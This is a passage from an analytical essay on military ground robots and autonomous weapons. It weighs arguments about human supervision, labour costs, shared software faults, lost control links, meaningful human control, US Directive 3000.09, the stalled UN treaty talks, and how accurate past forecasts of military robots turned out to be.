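| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are ambiguous, contested and changing | The load arrives or it does not |
| No long reasoning from common sense | Most command decisions need it | Seldom needed until a stranger blocks the way |
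| No need to explain the decision | Commanders and courts may demand reasons | Needed mainly after an accident |
| Tolerance for error | Often present, but not in a hostage rescue | A late or lost load is usually bearable |
| The task changes slowly | Both sides keep innovating | Shelling, mud and mines alter the track |
| No special mobility or dexterity | Fighting is physical, and systems break down constantly | Rough ground demands mobility, and repairs demand hands |

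The armed robot does worse on several rows. A wrong shot is much harder to tolerate than a late delivery, and somebody may have to justify it in court. The robot may also never receive data showing whether the person it shot was an enemy.

Lindsay agrees that limited automation is useful and names logistics among the most promising applications, with self-driving mining trucks on well-controlled routes as a civilian example. He thinks logistics suits automation because rules and standard procedures insulate it from the battlefield. But nothing insulates the last 10 km to the crossroads, where supplies move through combat conditions, so his argument supports automating the depot more clearly than automating the delivery.

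The objection that AI lacks reasoning ability is much weaker now than it was in 2023, when Lindsay could describe the leading AI systems as tools for prediction and treat general AI as science fiction. Current models plan and carry out long tasks that draw on broad background knowledge. But better reasoning does not provide data on a trick the enemy has just invented, or settle a dispute between allies about whom a robot may shoot.

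Lindsay also revives an older objection from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that the system's software would have to work reliably on first use, against weapons and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know in advance. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. As examples, Parnas cited programmers who flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes written on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

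Ground robots can fail on first use for the same reason, and the Ukrainian commander quoted by Euromaidan Press has seen many do so. But a ground war can last for years, so engineers can study a failed robot and send out a better one the following month, which missile-defence engineers could never have done. The enemy can also change tactics in that month, and people have to do the repairs.

Anthony King, a sociologist of war at the University of Exeter, reaches a similar conclusion by studying the people who build and buy these systems. In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous drone swarms can do, underestimate how much swarms depend on other weapons and wrongly presume that they favour the attacker. His later book, *AI, Automation, and War*, draws on interviews with more than 120 people in the US, Britain and Israel. According to the University of Exeter,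 it argues that AI will not automate war but will improve military intelligence and speed up planning. In *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, King (2025) adds that true autonomy is rare in combat "and will remain so", and that even swarms would need programmers and operators behind the front.

Interviews with insiders are good evidence of what armies are building now, but weaker evidence for "will remain so", which is a long-range forecast. DroneXL (2025) reports that Russia's V2U drone can fly more than 50 km, find a target and dive on it, apparently without a control link, although most drones in Ukraine still need operators. The V2U avoids the hardest parts of moving on land because it flies, but it chooses its own targets.

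Alnajar, who reviewed the book, finds a tension in King's own evidence from Gaza. Israel had produced 50 to 100 targets a year before its Gospel system greatly increased that number. King can fairly say that such a system supports people instead of replacing them, but if software proposes far more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has less time per target. At some point a person may still approve every strike while the software makes most of the judgments. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College describes the central challenge as determining when commanders should trust machine-supported conclusions.

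### Where the labour goes

In June 2022 Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, travelled with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. Although the drone was autonomous, eight people had to drive a convoy into no man's land, set up a communications array and hold their position for several hours. Others surveyed radio signals to plan the drone's route and analysed its pictures.

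In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, Watling (2024) responds to military leaders who hoped that robots would make up for poor recruitment. His premise is that many battlefield tasks need a minimum number of people, whatever equipment they have. Robots also add tasks, including maintenance, recovery and software repair, and enemy countermeasures create a need for more specialists. Watling concludes that robots mostly move people to other jobs and may well increase the total number needed.

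Watling illustrates this with a squad of 12 soldiers in three teams, which receives a small tracked robot with a machine gun and a surveillance drone. The robot cannot assault a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners, so two of the teams stay as they are. The third team normally provides covering fire, and in tests robots have done that more accurately than human gunners. But Watling has watched robots keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate. One soldier therefore has to stay with the robot, and a second has to stay with the first in case of injury. The drone operator, who is watching a screen, should not be alone near the enemy either. If each team has four members, the squad might save one soldier, but the robot could easily require an extra mechanic.

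Larger groups of robots need fewer supervisors per robot. Watling accepts that two people could oversee the engagements of all the robots in an anti-tank platoon. This concedes a lot to the forecasters, because it covers the use of force as well as driving. But he objects that those two people must sleep, and that someone must maintain the engines, sensors, weapons, radios and software. The mechanic who repairs the tracks may not know how to debug the code. In trials in Britain and the United States, Watling saw robots drive onto ground too soft to hold them. A stuck robot that is too heavy to lift needs a towing vehicle, which needs its own crew and maintenance.

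If *F* is fan-out and *s* is the number of support staff per robot, the total number of people per robot is 1/*F* + *s*. In the earlier example, one supervisor, two mechanics and a drone pilot looked after four robots, so *F* is 4, *s* is 0.75 and the total is one person per robot. If better software raised fan-out from 4 to 40 and nothing else changed, the total would fall only to about 0.78. Halving the support staff without improving fan-out would reduce it to about 0.63.

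Watling's best-known example is the Reaper, a large US surveillance and strike drone. It seemed to save labour at first because two people could crew it at a time. By the 2010s, keeping one Reaper on patrol could involve as many as 150 people, partly because analysts had to make sense of everything it collected. Automation has since reduced that number. The example shows how a useful machine can create work for more people, but many of those analysts were doing work that earlier aircraft had not made possible. To show that robots save no labour, a critic would have to compare the number of people needed for the same job with and without them, such as delivering a tonne of ammunition.

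Headcount also leaves out where people are. A driver who becomes a mechanic 20 km behind the front still counts as one person, but is much less likely to die. This is probably the best answer to Watling, and his evidence is compatible with it, since he describes labour moving to support companies. But it fails if the army sends a recovery crew forward every time a robot gets stuck.

More recent commentary is similarly divided. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes swarms as software and hardware that let one operator control several machines on land, at sea or in the air. This description addresses *F* but not *s*. In *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, the campaign group Drone Wars expects the need to check AI output to cancel most of the staff savings. Its example, mistakes by chatbots, does not measure how many mechanics and tow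 trucks the machines need.

### Shared faults and lost links

Paul Scharre, who had attended the 2015 workshop, published a study of autonomous weapons the following year. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, grants that such weapons may work properly under most conditions, and that some limited uses would be lawful. He asks what happens when they go wrong. For Scharre, the damage a system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long a person needs to correct it. His argument runs as follows:

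1. Nobody can test complex software in every situation it may meet, especially when an enemy is trying to fool it.
2. Unlikely failures will therefore happen eventually.
3. Weapons of the same type can share the same flaw, so many of them may fail at once.
4. An autonomous weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets until a person stops it or it runs out of ammunition.
5. Autonomous weapons therefore carry a risk of mass killing by mistake, including of friendly troops, that is much smaller when a person must approve each attack.

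If 100 robots each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and they fail independently, one fails per day on average, and five or more fail together on about one day in 300. If a single shared flaw causes all the failures, all 100 robots fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the average would miss the difference.

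The time a supervisor takes to react adds to the danger. Suppose a faulty armed robot attacks a new target every five seconds, and its supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice the fault, understand it and stop the robot. The robot would make about six wrong attacks. Fifty robots with the same fault would make about 300, even if each had its own supervisor who reacted just as fast. With a human in the loop, each attack would first need a person's approval.

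Approval works as a safeguard only if the person is paying attention. A supervisor with three seconds per request, as in the earlier example of 200 robots, may approve the mistake. Scharre accepts that people also make errors and commit atrocities, and that machines may outperform them in normal conditions. Human errors can also spread, as when one false report leads a whole battalion to fire on its neighbours. Shared software has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every robot. An army can also try each update on a few robots first, or run different software in different units, though the second option gives Watling's mechanics more to learn. These measures reduce the risk but do not help much when the flaw first appears in battle. There is some precedent for this concern, since US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

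The same argument is weaker for supply robots. If a shared fault stops every robot in the brigade, soldiers may run short of ammunition, possibly on the day the enemy attacks. That could be a disaster, but a halted supply robot does not attack anyone, and the army can keep some crewed trucks in reserve.

Scharre's argument also depends on communications. A robot with a human on the loop becomes what Scharre calls fully autonomous once its control link fails. Designers can make it stop, return or carry on. An undated article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical swarm of 500 drones that carries on, sharing information over short-range connections and dividing up targets while the enemy jams its links to people. Losing contact with headquarters hardly weakens this imagined swarm.

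Robots that need no communications link are harder to jam, but they are also harder to correct, and headquarters cannot call the swarm off. An army can accept that trade-off for a supply robot that might take a wrong turn. For an armed robot at a crossroads that farmers use, the need to resist jamming conflicts directly with the need to be able to stop a mistake.

Scharre's recent position on speed is closer to the forecasters' than this might suggest. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he described warfare gradually approaching a "battlefield singularity", in which combat moves too fast for people to control, and defended human judgment despite its flaws. Scharre (2026) supports the Pentagon's emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but writes that the processes for assuring its reliability will need to catch up.

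### Questions that evidence can answer

Much of this dispute is about measurable quantities. Any test would need an active enemy, or at least a realistic simulation of one, because Watts and Watling both expect the enemy to cause much of the trouble. It would also need to report results for supply robots and armed robots separately.

| Subject | What to measure | Result that would favour the forecasters | Result that would favour the critics |
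|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Missed faults and wrong approvals as one person takes on more robots | Errors stay rare with dozens of robots | Errors climb after the first few |
| Links | How often and for how long contact fails, and what robots finish without it | Robots complete most trips safely during a loss of contact | Robots stop, get lost or need a person within minutes |
| Failure | Interventions per kilometre and per hour, and how many robots fail together | Interventions keep falling at the front as well as in trials, and failures stay isolated | Trial results do not carry over, or one fault affects many robots |
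| Labour | Everyone needed for the same job, and how many of them are within enemy range | Fewer people in total, or as many people in much less danger | As many people or more, with recovery crews still going forward |

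## Arguments for full autonomy and for a fixed minimum of human control

The critics expect people to stay involved because robots will keep failing. Advocates of full autonomy expect war to force armies to let robots act, and even fire, without waiting for human approval. Supporters of a fixed minimum of human control argue that people must keep some decisions even if the robots become almost perfect. These last two groups doubt that moderate supervision can last. Advocates of full autonomy think competition will push armies to reduce it further, while supporters of a minimum fear that human authorisation will become a formality unless the law specifies what it involves.

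### The case for machines that choose targets

Advocates of full autonomy argue that it is necessary because the enemy jams control links, soldiers are scarce, and waiting for human approval gives an advantage to an opponent that does not wait. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were the logical next step. Later that year T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, made a moral case in *Autonomous Weapons Are the Moral Choice*, arguing that an army that refuses such weapons risks defeat and more deaths among its own soldiers when it fights one that uses them.

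The Pentagon has apparently considered similar reasoning. According to Sputnik (2026), the revised US targeting doctrine keeps the rule that people initiate actions but allows for a later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI might then require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying a Western news report about an internal document, so the exact wording is uncertain.

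The US is also reorganising around autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the follow-up to defence secretary Pete Hegseth's proposal for a command devoted to them. A new command is good evidence that the Pentagon wants many more of these weapons, but not of whether humans or the weapons will choose the targets.

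Jamming is probably the best argument for full autonomy, because the enemy chooses when to do it. Suppose the link to the machine gun at the crossroads works 95% of the time. An enemy who knows that the gun holds fire without a link will jam the link first and attack ten minutes later. The link may then fail just when the army needs the gun, even if its monthly average is high.

The effect of waiting for approval varies much more. A fighter who sprints across a 20-metre gap between two buildings at 4 metres per second is in view for five seconds. If the approver needs eight seconds to receive the picture, look at it and answer, the gun cannot fire in time. A fighter who walks up 400 metres of open road is in view for about five minutes, so an eight-second delay hardly matters. The argument from speed is therefore strong for close fighting among buildings but weak for a gun that watches a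 long, empty road.

The shortage of soldiers gives only limited support to full autonomy. If 100 armed robots each need one person on duty around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, the army needs 300 people. If one person can supervise ten robots, it needs 30. Better self-driving and alarms would achieve most of that reduction while a human still approved every shot. Removing human approval would reduce the staff by at most 30 more, and the army would still need people to repair the robots.

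If one side drops human approval and shoots first, the other has a reason to follow. Both may end up with faster guns, more mistaken shots and no lasting advantage, and neither can easily restore approval alone. But this competitive pressure exists only if dropping approval helps the army that does it. An army whose software often mistakes its own soldiers for the enemy would mostly hurt itself, so it has a selfish reason to keep human approval whatever its opponent does.

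### From a lost link to an independent gun

A robot that may lose its control link must be able to continue without instructions. The supply robot therefore needs software that can finish the trip or drive home, but losing the link is not a reason to let it use force.

The armed robot needs the same driving software, but its designers can choose among several rules for the gun.

| Rule when the link fails | Who chooses the target | Main cost |
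|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and stay | Nobody, because the robot does not shoot | The enemy can walk past the robot or destroy it |
| Hold fire and withdraw | Nobody, because the robot does not shoot | The crossroads has no defender |
| Finish an attack that a person has approved | A person | The target may surrender, or civilians may come close |
| Fire at a class of target in a marked area for a set time | A person chooses the class, and the robot picks the individuals | Nobody can correct a mistaken identification |
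| Fire at whatever the robot judges hostile | The robot | Nobody has set limits on its mistakes |

Existing weapons show that several of these rules are practical. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US drone that crashes into its target, could pursue a selected target after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, drones could adjust their flight after losing radio contact, but operators still selected the final targets on their screens. In both cases, a person chose the target and the machine took over movement at the end of the attack.

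Other weapons have operated with more autonomy. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. This is much easier than telling a fighter from a farmer, because a radar emits a signal that reveals it and a farmer would not be carrying one. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but its maker disputes this.

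The argument that a robot must choose targets because its link may fail holds only if the robot must stay where it is during the failure, holding fire there is unacceptable, no cable, second radio or nearby soldier can replace the link, and the robot can identify people well enough in that place. All of these conditions may be met at some times and places. Even then, they justify a limited permission, such as firing at vehicles on one stretch of road until dawn, rather than general freedom to choose targets.

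The original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already separated autonomy in movement from autonomy in attack. If an unmanned platform lost contact, it could keep moving, but a semi-autonomous weapon aboard it could attack only targets that an operator had selected.

Advocates of autonomy have a good argument in reply. Armies have long used landmines that kill whoever steps on them, and a robot that can at least try to recognise civilians would be an improvement. But many countries agreed by treaty to ban anti-personnel mines because the mines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Several of Russia's neighbours have since left the treaty, which suggests that a ban can weaken when governments feel threatened.

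### Decisions that should stay with people

Arguments for a fixed minimum of human control draw on the law of war, responsibility and human dignity. Some of them depend on how well machines perform, and those will weaken as the machines improve.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to aim only at fighters. How well a robot can do this depends on both its software and who uses the road. Suppose ten enemy fighters and 90 other people approach the crossroads in a month, and the robot classifies 95% of each group correctly. If it shoots everyone it classifies as an enemy, it will shoot at nine or ten fighters and four or five other people, so about a third of its targets will be mistakes. If civilians have left and only two other people approach, about one target in 100 will be a mistake. Because software that is tolerable in one place could be appalling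 in another, somebody has to know who uses the road where the robot is deployed.

A human approver also makes mistakes, particularly when frightened or tired. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because it need not shoot to protect itself. If realistic tests showed fewer wrongful deaths without a human approver, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants would by itself give little reason to keep one.

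Proportionality is harder to reduce to an error rate. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose four enemy soldiers take cover beside a bus full of villagers at a crossroads. Stopping them may matter little on an ordinary day but a great deal if a friendly brigade is about to retreat through the crossroads. Whether the attack is proportionate depends on the commander's plan and on how much civilian harm the commander thinks the plan can justify.

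Today's AI systems could reason about such a case much better than those of a few years ago. The harder question is who has the authority to make the trade-off. A robot cut off from headquarters may also be following an outdated plan. Opponents of a fixed minimum answer that the law binds commanders, who can make the judgment before sending the robot out. That is reasonable for a ten-minute mission, but a commander who approves every attack for the next month has to judge the risk to people whose presence nobody can foresee.

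The argument about responsibility concerns wrongful killings that nobody intended. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it might be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict the machine's choice, or the commander, who did not make it, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths a weapon causes in war, it should not be used.

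An army could respond by making one officer answerable for everything the robot does. This would give officers a strong motive to be careful and close at least part of the responsibility gap. But an officer can accept the blame for a shooting without having had any control over it. So the responsibility argument supports naming a commander, testing the robot and keeping good records more directly than it supports requiring a person to approve each shot.

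The argument from dignity supports a human decision for each attack on a person, or something close to it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that somebody should have to make the decision to kill and bear its weight. A machine that matches a body to a profile does not understand that it is ending a life, so on this view the objection would remain even if the machine made no errors.

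Critics object that a soldier killed by a shell gets no individual consideration either, and that most people would prefer an accurate machine to a careless gunner. Supporters can answer that somebody chose to fire the shell. That answer is stronger for a gunner who watched the target than for one who shelled a map square, and it may not convince people who don't already share the intuition. The dignity argument also has little bearing on a robot that attacks an empty vehicle. It is the argument that better technology is least likely to weaken, and perhaps also the one on which governments are least likely to agree.

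### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to prominence in 2013. It means that a person must do more than switch a weapon on. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to make this idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that designers and trainers should have made effective control possible.

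None of this necessarily requires a person to approve each shot. An operator who sends a munition against a known radar on an empty hill may satisfy all of it before launch. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a stricter position, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would limit the rest by type of target, place, duration and scale. Under these rules, the gun at the crossroads could perhaps fire by itself at tanks for an hour on a road without civilians, but never at a person on foot.

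The usual objection is that a nominal approver satisfies only the wording of a requirement for human control. A soldier might see a red box around a blurred figure, have three seconds to answer, be unable to check another camera and have to explain every refusal to a superior. This soldier is technically in the loop, because the gun cannot fire until a button is pressed, but the software has made almost the whole decision.

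Approval records alone cannot show whether a soldier is checking the software's requests. If the soldier approves 198 out of 200, either the software is excellent or the soldier has stopped looking. An army could find out which by adding known mistakes to the requests during an exercise. A soldier who stops 18 of 20 false targets is exercising control, while one who stops only three is mostly approving whatever the machine chooses.

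Advocates of full autonomy can use this objection too. If human approval is often only nominal, they can argue, armies should admit it and put the effort into better software and tighter limits on where the robot operates. Supporters of a minimum would rather make approval meaningful by guaranteeing time, information and the freedom to refuse. But if each decision needs at least 20 seconds, one person can handle no more than three a minute. The number of armed robots per person therefore depends on how many targets they present at the height of an assault, rather than in a quiet week.

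A minimum of this kind requires humans to keep making one kind of decision, but supervision can still be reduced a lot elsewhere. Nobody has to steer the armed robot, let alone the supply robot, so each robot can have fewer people supervising it, and they can intervene less often.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It applies to weapons, so it does not restrict self-driving by unarmed supply robots. As Just Security explains, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

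US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They don't need constant control, and a human need not be in the loop, but the people who authorise and operate a weapon must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, though the directive exempts some, including certain defensive systems with a human on the loop.

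The Pentagon has not formally defined "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the UN explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is sensible, since a gun that shoots down incoming rockets at sea needs different supervision from a gun on a village road. But it gives an officer in the field no specific number of seconds, size of area or length of mission to apply.

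The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a drone swarm sets out to attack such a formation 20 minutes after a scout has seen it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, as is the commander's responsibility if it attacks unlawfully. An order that covers a road junction for 45 days separates a person's judgment from the target much more than this 20-minute delay does. An order to shoot any hostile soldier would probably be too broad to count as selecting a group, in which case the robot would be an autonomous weapon and need the stricter review.

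According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled publicly, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in such weapons.

The definitions above applied in July 2026 and may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security described the memorandum as recent on 24 July, so the deadline fell no later than 22 October.

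In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. But "authority" could mean approving each target or giving a general order weeks before, so the provision's wording would matter as much as its legal status.

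### The UN talks

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree to negotiate one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

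Much of the dispute was over whether the existing law of war is enough. Russia argued that it already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary standards. Most of the participating governments replied that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the effort to adopt a binding protocol.

Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday the protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate"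 and the prohibitions had gone.

A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Countries will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is over, and that decision will again be by consensus. Russia and the United States have kept a veto over every later stage. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

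Countries therefore have no agreed text for the ban that the 2015 forecasters assumed combatants would obey. Supporters could still negotiate a treaty in a forum that doesn't require consensus, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The argument from competition would still apply to an army facing a non-member.

### US and Chinese statements

In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Citing a White House statement, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) described this in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* as the two countries' first such declaration. The declaration did not cover conventional weapons such as ground robots.

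Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the understanding afterwards in a television interview, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He said in one sentence that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later spoke of launching a "major military operation".

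If the understanding covers any military decision, it applies to a single burst from the machine gun at the crossroads, and arguably even to the supply robot's choice of route. A general could order an offensive and leave every shot in it to machines if the understanding covers only major operations. Human involvement could also mean anything from approving a target to signing a plan.

The Reuters report is based on Bessent's interview and cites no written agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The two countries had put some AI commitments in writing in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no commitment on human control of weapons.

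Even a written promise would depend on its definitions. According to Breaking Defense, China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it is running. Under that definition, an armed robot that picked every target by itself but could be shut off would not count as autonomous.

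## How earlier forecasts of ground robots turned out

American forecasts of ground robots for 2015 and 2020 can now be checked. The forecasters were fairly good at predicting which machines would exist, but much worse at predicting how many an army would have and by when. They hardly ever said how many people the machines would need.

### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, then director of the US Army Research Laboratory, checked old forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for descriptions of war in 2020 and chose five that were specific enough to assess. One was a novel by Ralph Peters, then a US Army intelligence officer. The others were a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and the findings of an Army project called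 Army After Next. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements about ground war technology, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided".

Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each statement received between four and ten ratings, for a total of 637. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing rating rather than the average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

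The mean score was 0.76, but it varied a lot by subject.

| Category | Statements | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Platforms (vehicles, aircraft and other means of movement) | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and collecting information | 14 | 0.95 |
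| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

Kott and Perconti grouped the first four categories as physical technologies, which averaged 0.65, and the other three as information technologies, which averaged 0.87. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, the forecasters were right on 36 of the 38 information statements and 30 of the 43 physical ones. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but that calculation treats the statements as independent. Many overlap, so the true uncertainty is greater. Kott and Perconti also cite a 2002 review that shows a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields.

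A ground robot needs both kinds of technology, so the 2050 forecasts are probably more reliable about how well robots will see and report than about how well they will cross mud or right themselves in a ditch.

Only two of the 19 statements behind the 0.66 for platforms concern unmanned ground vehicles, so it is not a score for ground robots. Most of the others are about things like drones, fuel cells, tilt-rotor aircraft and exoskeletons. The 0.76 combines the predictions of several forecasters, who sometimes disagreed. For example, Peters imagined an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

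### What counted as a success

The two statements about ground robots were that an unmanned vehicle would serve as a scout and that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Of the nine assessors who rated the first, seven gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0.3. Of the eight who rated the second, six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. Given these ratings, both final scores were presumably at or close to 1.

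This may surprise anyone who looked for robot tanks in 2018, but the test Kott and Perconti applied was easy to meet. They counted a technology as real if a complete system had passed its tests and demonstrations in any technologically developed country, if a company offered it for sale, or if an army was using it, even experimentally. One remote-controlled scout on trial with a single unit would have been enough, even if it had its own driver and mechanic.

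Kott and Perconti chose this test because armies often wait to buy a new technology until a war makes them need it, and the lack of a war is not a flaw in an engineer's forecast. The test suits a research manager deciding what to fund, but it is of little use to a commander who wants to know how many soldiers to assign to the robots.

Two other measures gave higher figures. The assessors found 81% of the statements at least half true, and Kott and Perconti judged that 89% described a promising line of research that people were still investing in. By the second measure, a forecast would count as correct even if engineers kept improving the robot it described but never finished it.

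A test that includes the date can give a much lower figure. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval. For a forecast 20 years ahead, that allows six years either way. Only 14% of the forecasts made 11 or more years ahead passed. Fye and colleagues looked at a different set of technologies, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference in the test probably explains much of the gap.

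Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. For example, they changed "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" to "X will be available". Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten inventions an even chance, and eight appear. This method would score the forecaster at 80%, although a better forecaster would have given higher odds. The study therefore cannot show whether the forecasters were as confident as they should have been.

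It also leaves out developments the forecasters missed, which Kott and Perconti consider a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the statements. Bomb disposal may be an example, because it became one of the US Army's main uses for ground robots but none of the 81 statements mentions it.

The timing of the assessment probably made the forecasts look worse. Kott and Perconti published in 2018, so they would have counted a forecast as a failure if the machine it described first appeared in 2019, and some of the Army After Next forecasts were for 2025.

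The choice of material may have worked in their favour. Kott and Perconti left out works that made no specific predictions about technology, including a 1998 article by Stephen Biddle, who doubts that new weapons transform war. Sceptics who expect little to change rarely predict that a particular technology will exist, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts.

Kott also writes long-range forecasts, and he and Perconti concluded that such forecasts can help guide research spending, which was their laboratory's job. The assessors worked for the Army too. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but they would be easier to trust if the assessors had come from outside the Army.

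### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

In 2000 the US Congress set the armed forces a goal that by 2015 "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". The goal was in the defence act for fiscal 2001, part of *Public Law 106–398*. A goal is not quite a forecast, because legislators may set one to push an army to do more than they expect it to achieve. But Congress presumably thought this one was within reach, since the act also told the Secretary of Defense to report how the Army would buy enough robots to meet it, and reserved $100 million for programmes to demonstrate unmanned combat aircraft and ground vehicles.

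The act's definitions made the target easier to meet than it sounds. A remotely controlled vehicle counted as unmanned, so the Army could have met the goal even if every robot had a full-time remote driver. "Operational ground combat vehicles" meant only those bought through Future Combat Systems, a programme to equip the Army with a new family of networked crewed and unmanned vehicles.

Later accounts often describe a larger goal. In 2020 FedScoop, a news site on government technology, described it as 30% of all Army vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Required Supplementary Stewardship Information* lists 45,888 tracked combat vehicles in September 2000, and a third of those would have been about 15,300 robots. But according to the Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System*, the Army planned to deploy the first brigade with the new equipment in fiscal 2015 and to have 15 such brigades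 by 2025. Even if the Army had kept to that schedule, the goal would have applied to about one brigade at its deadline.

The Army missed the target anyway. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, expected the service to fall well short. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically too difficult. By then the Pentagon had also cancelled Future Combat Systems, the only programme whose vehicles the act counted.

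### The robots of Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned, according to Gordon's RAND history of the program (2012). Several groups of experts who looked at its robots early on were more cautious about when the robots would arrive than about whether they would.

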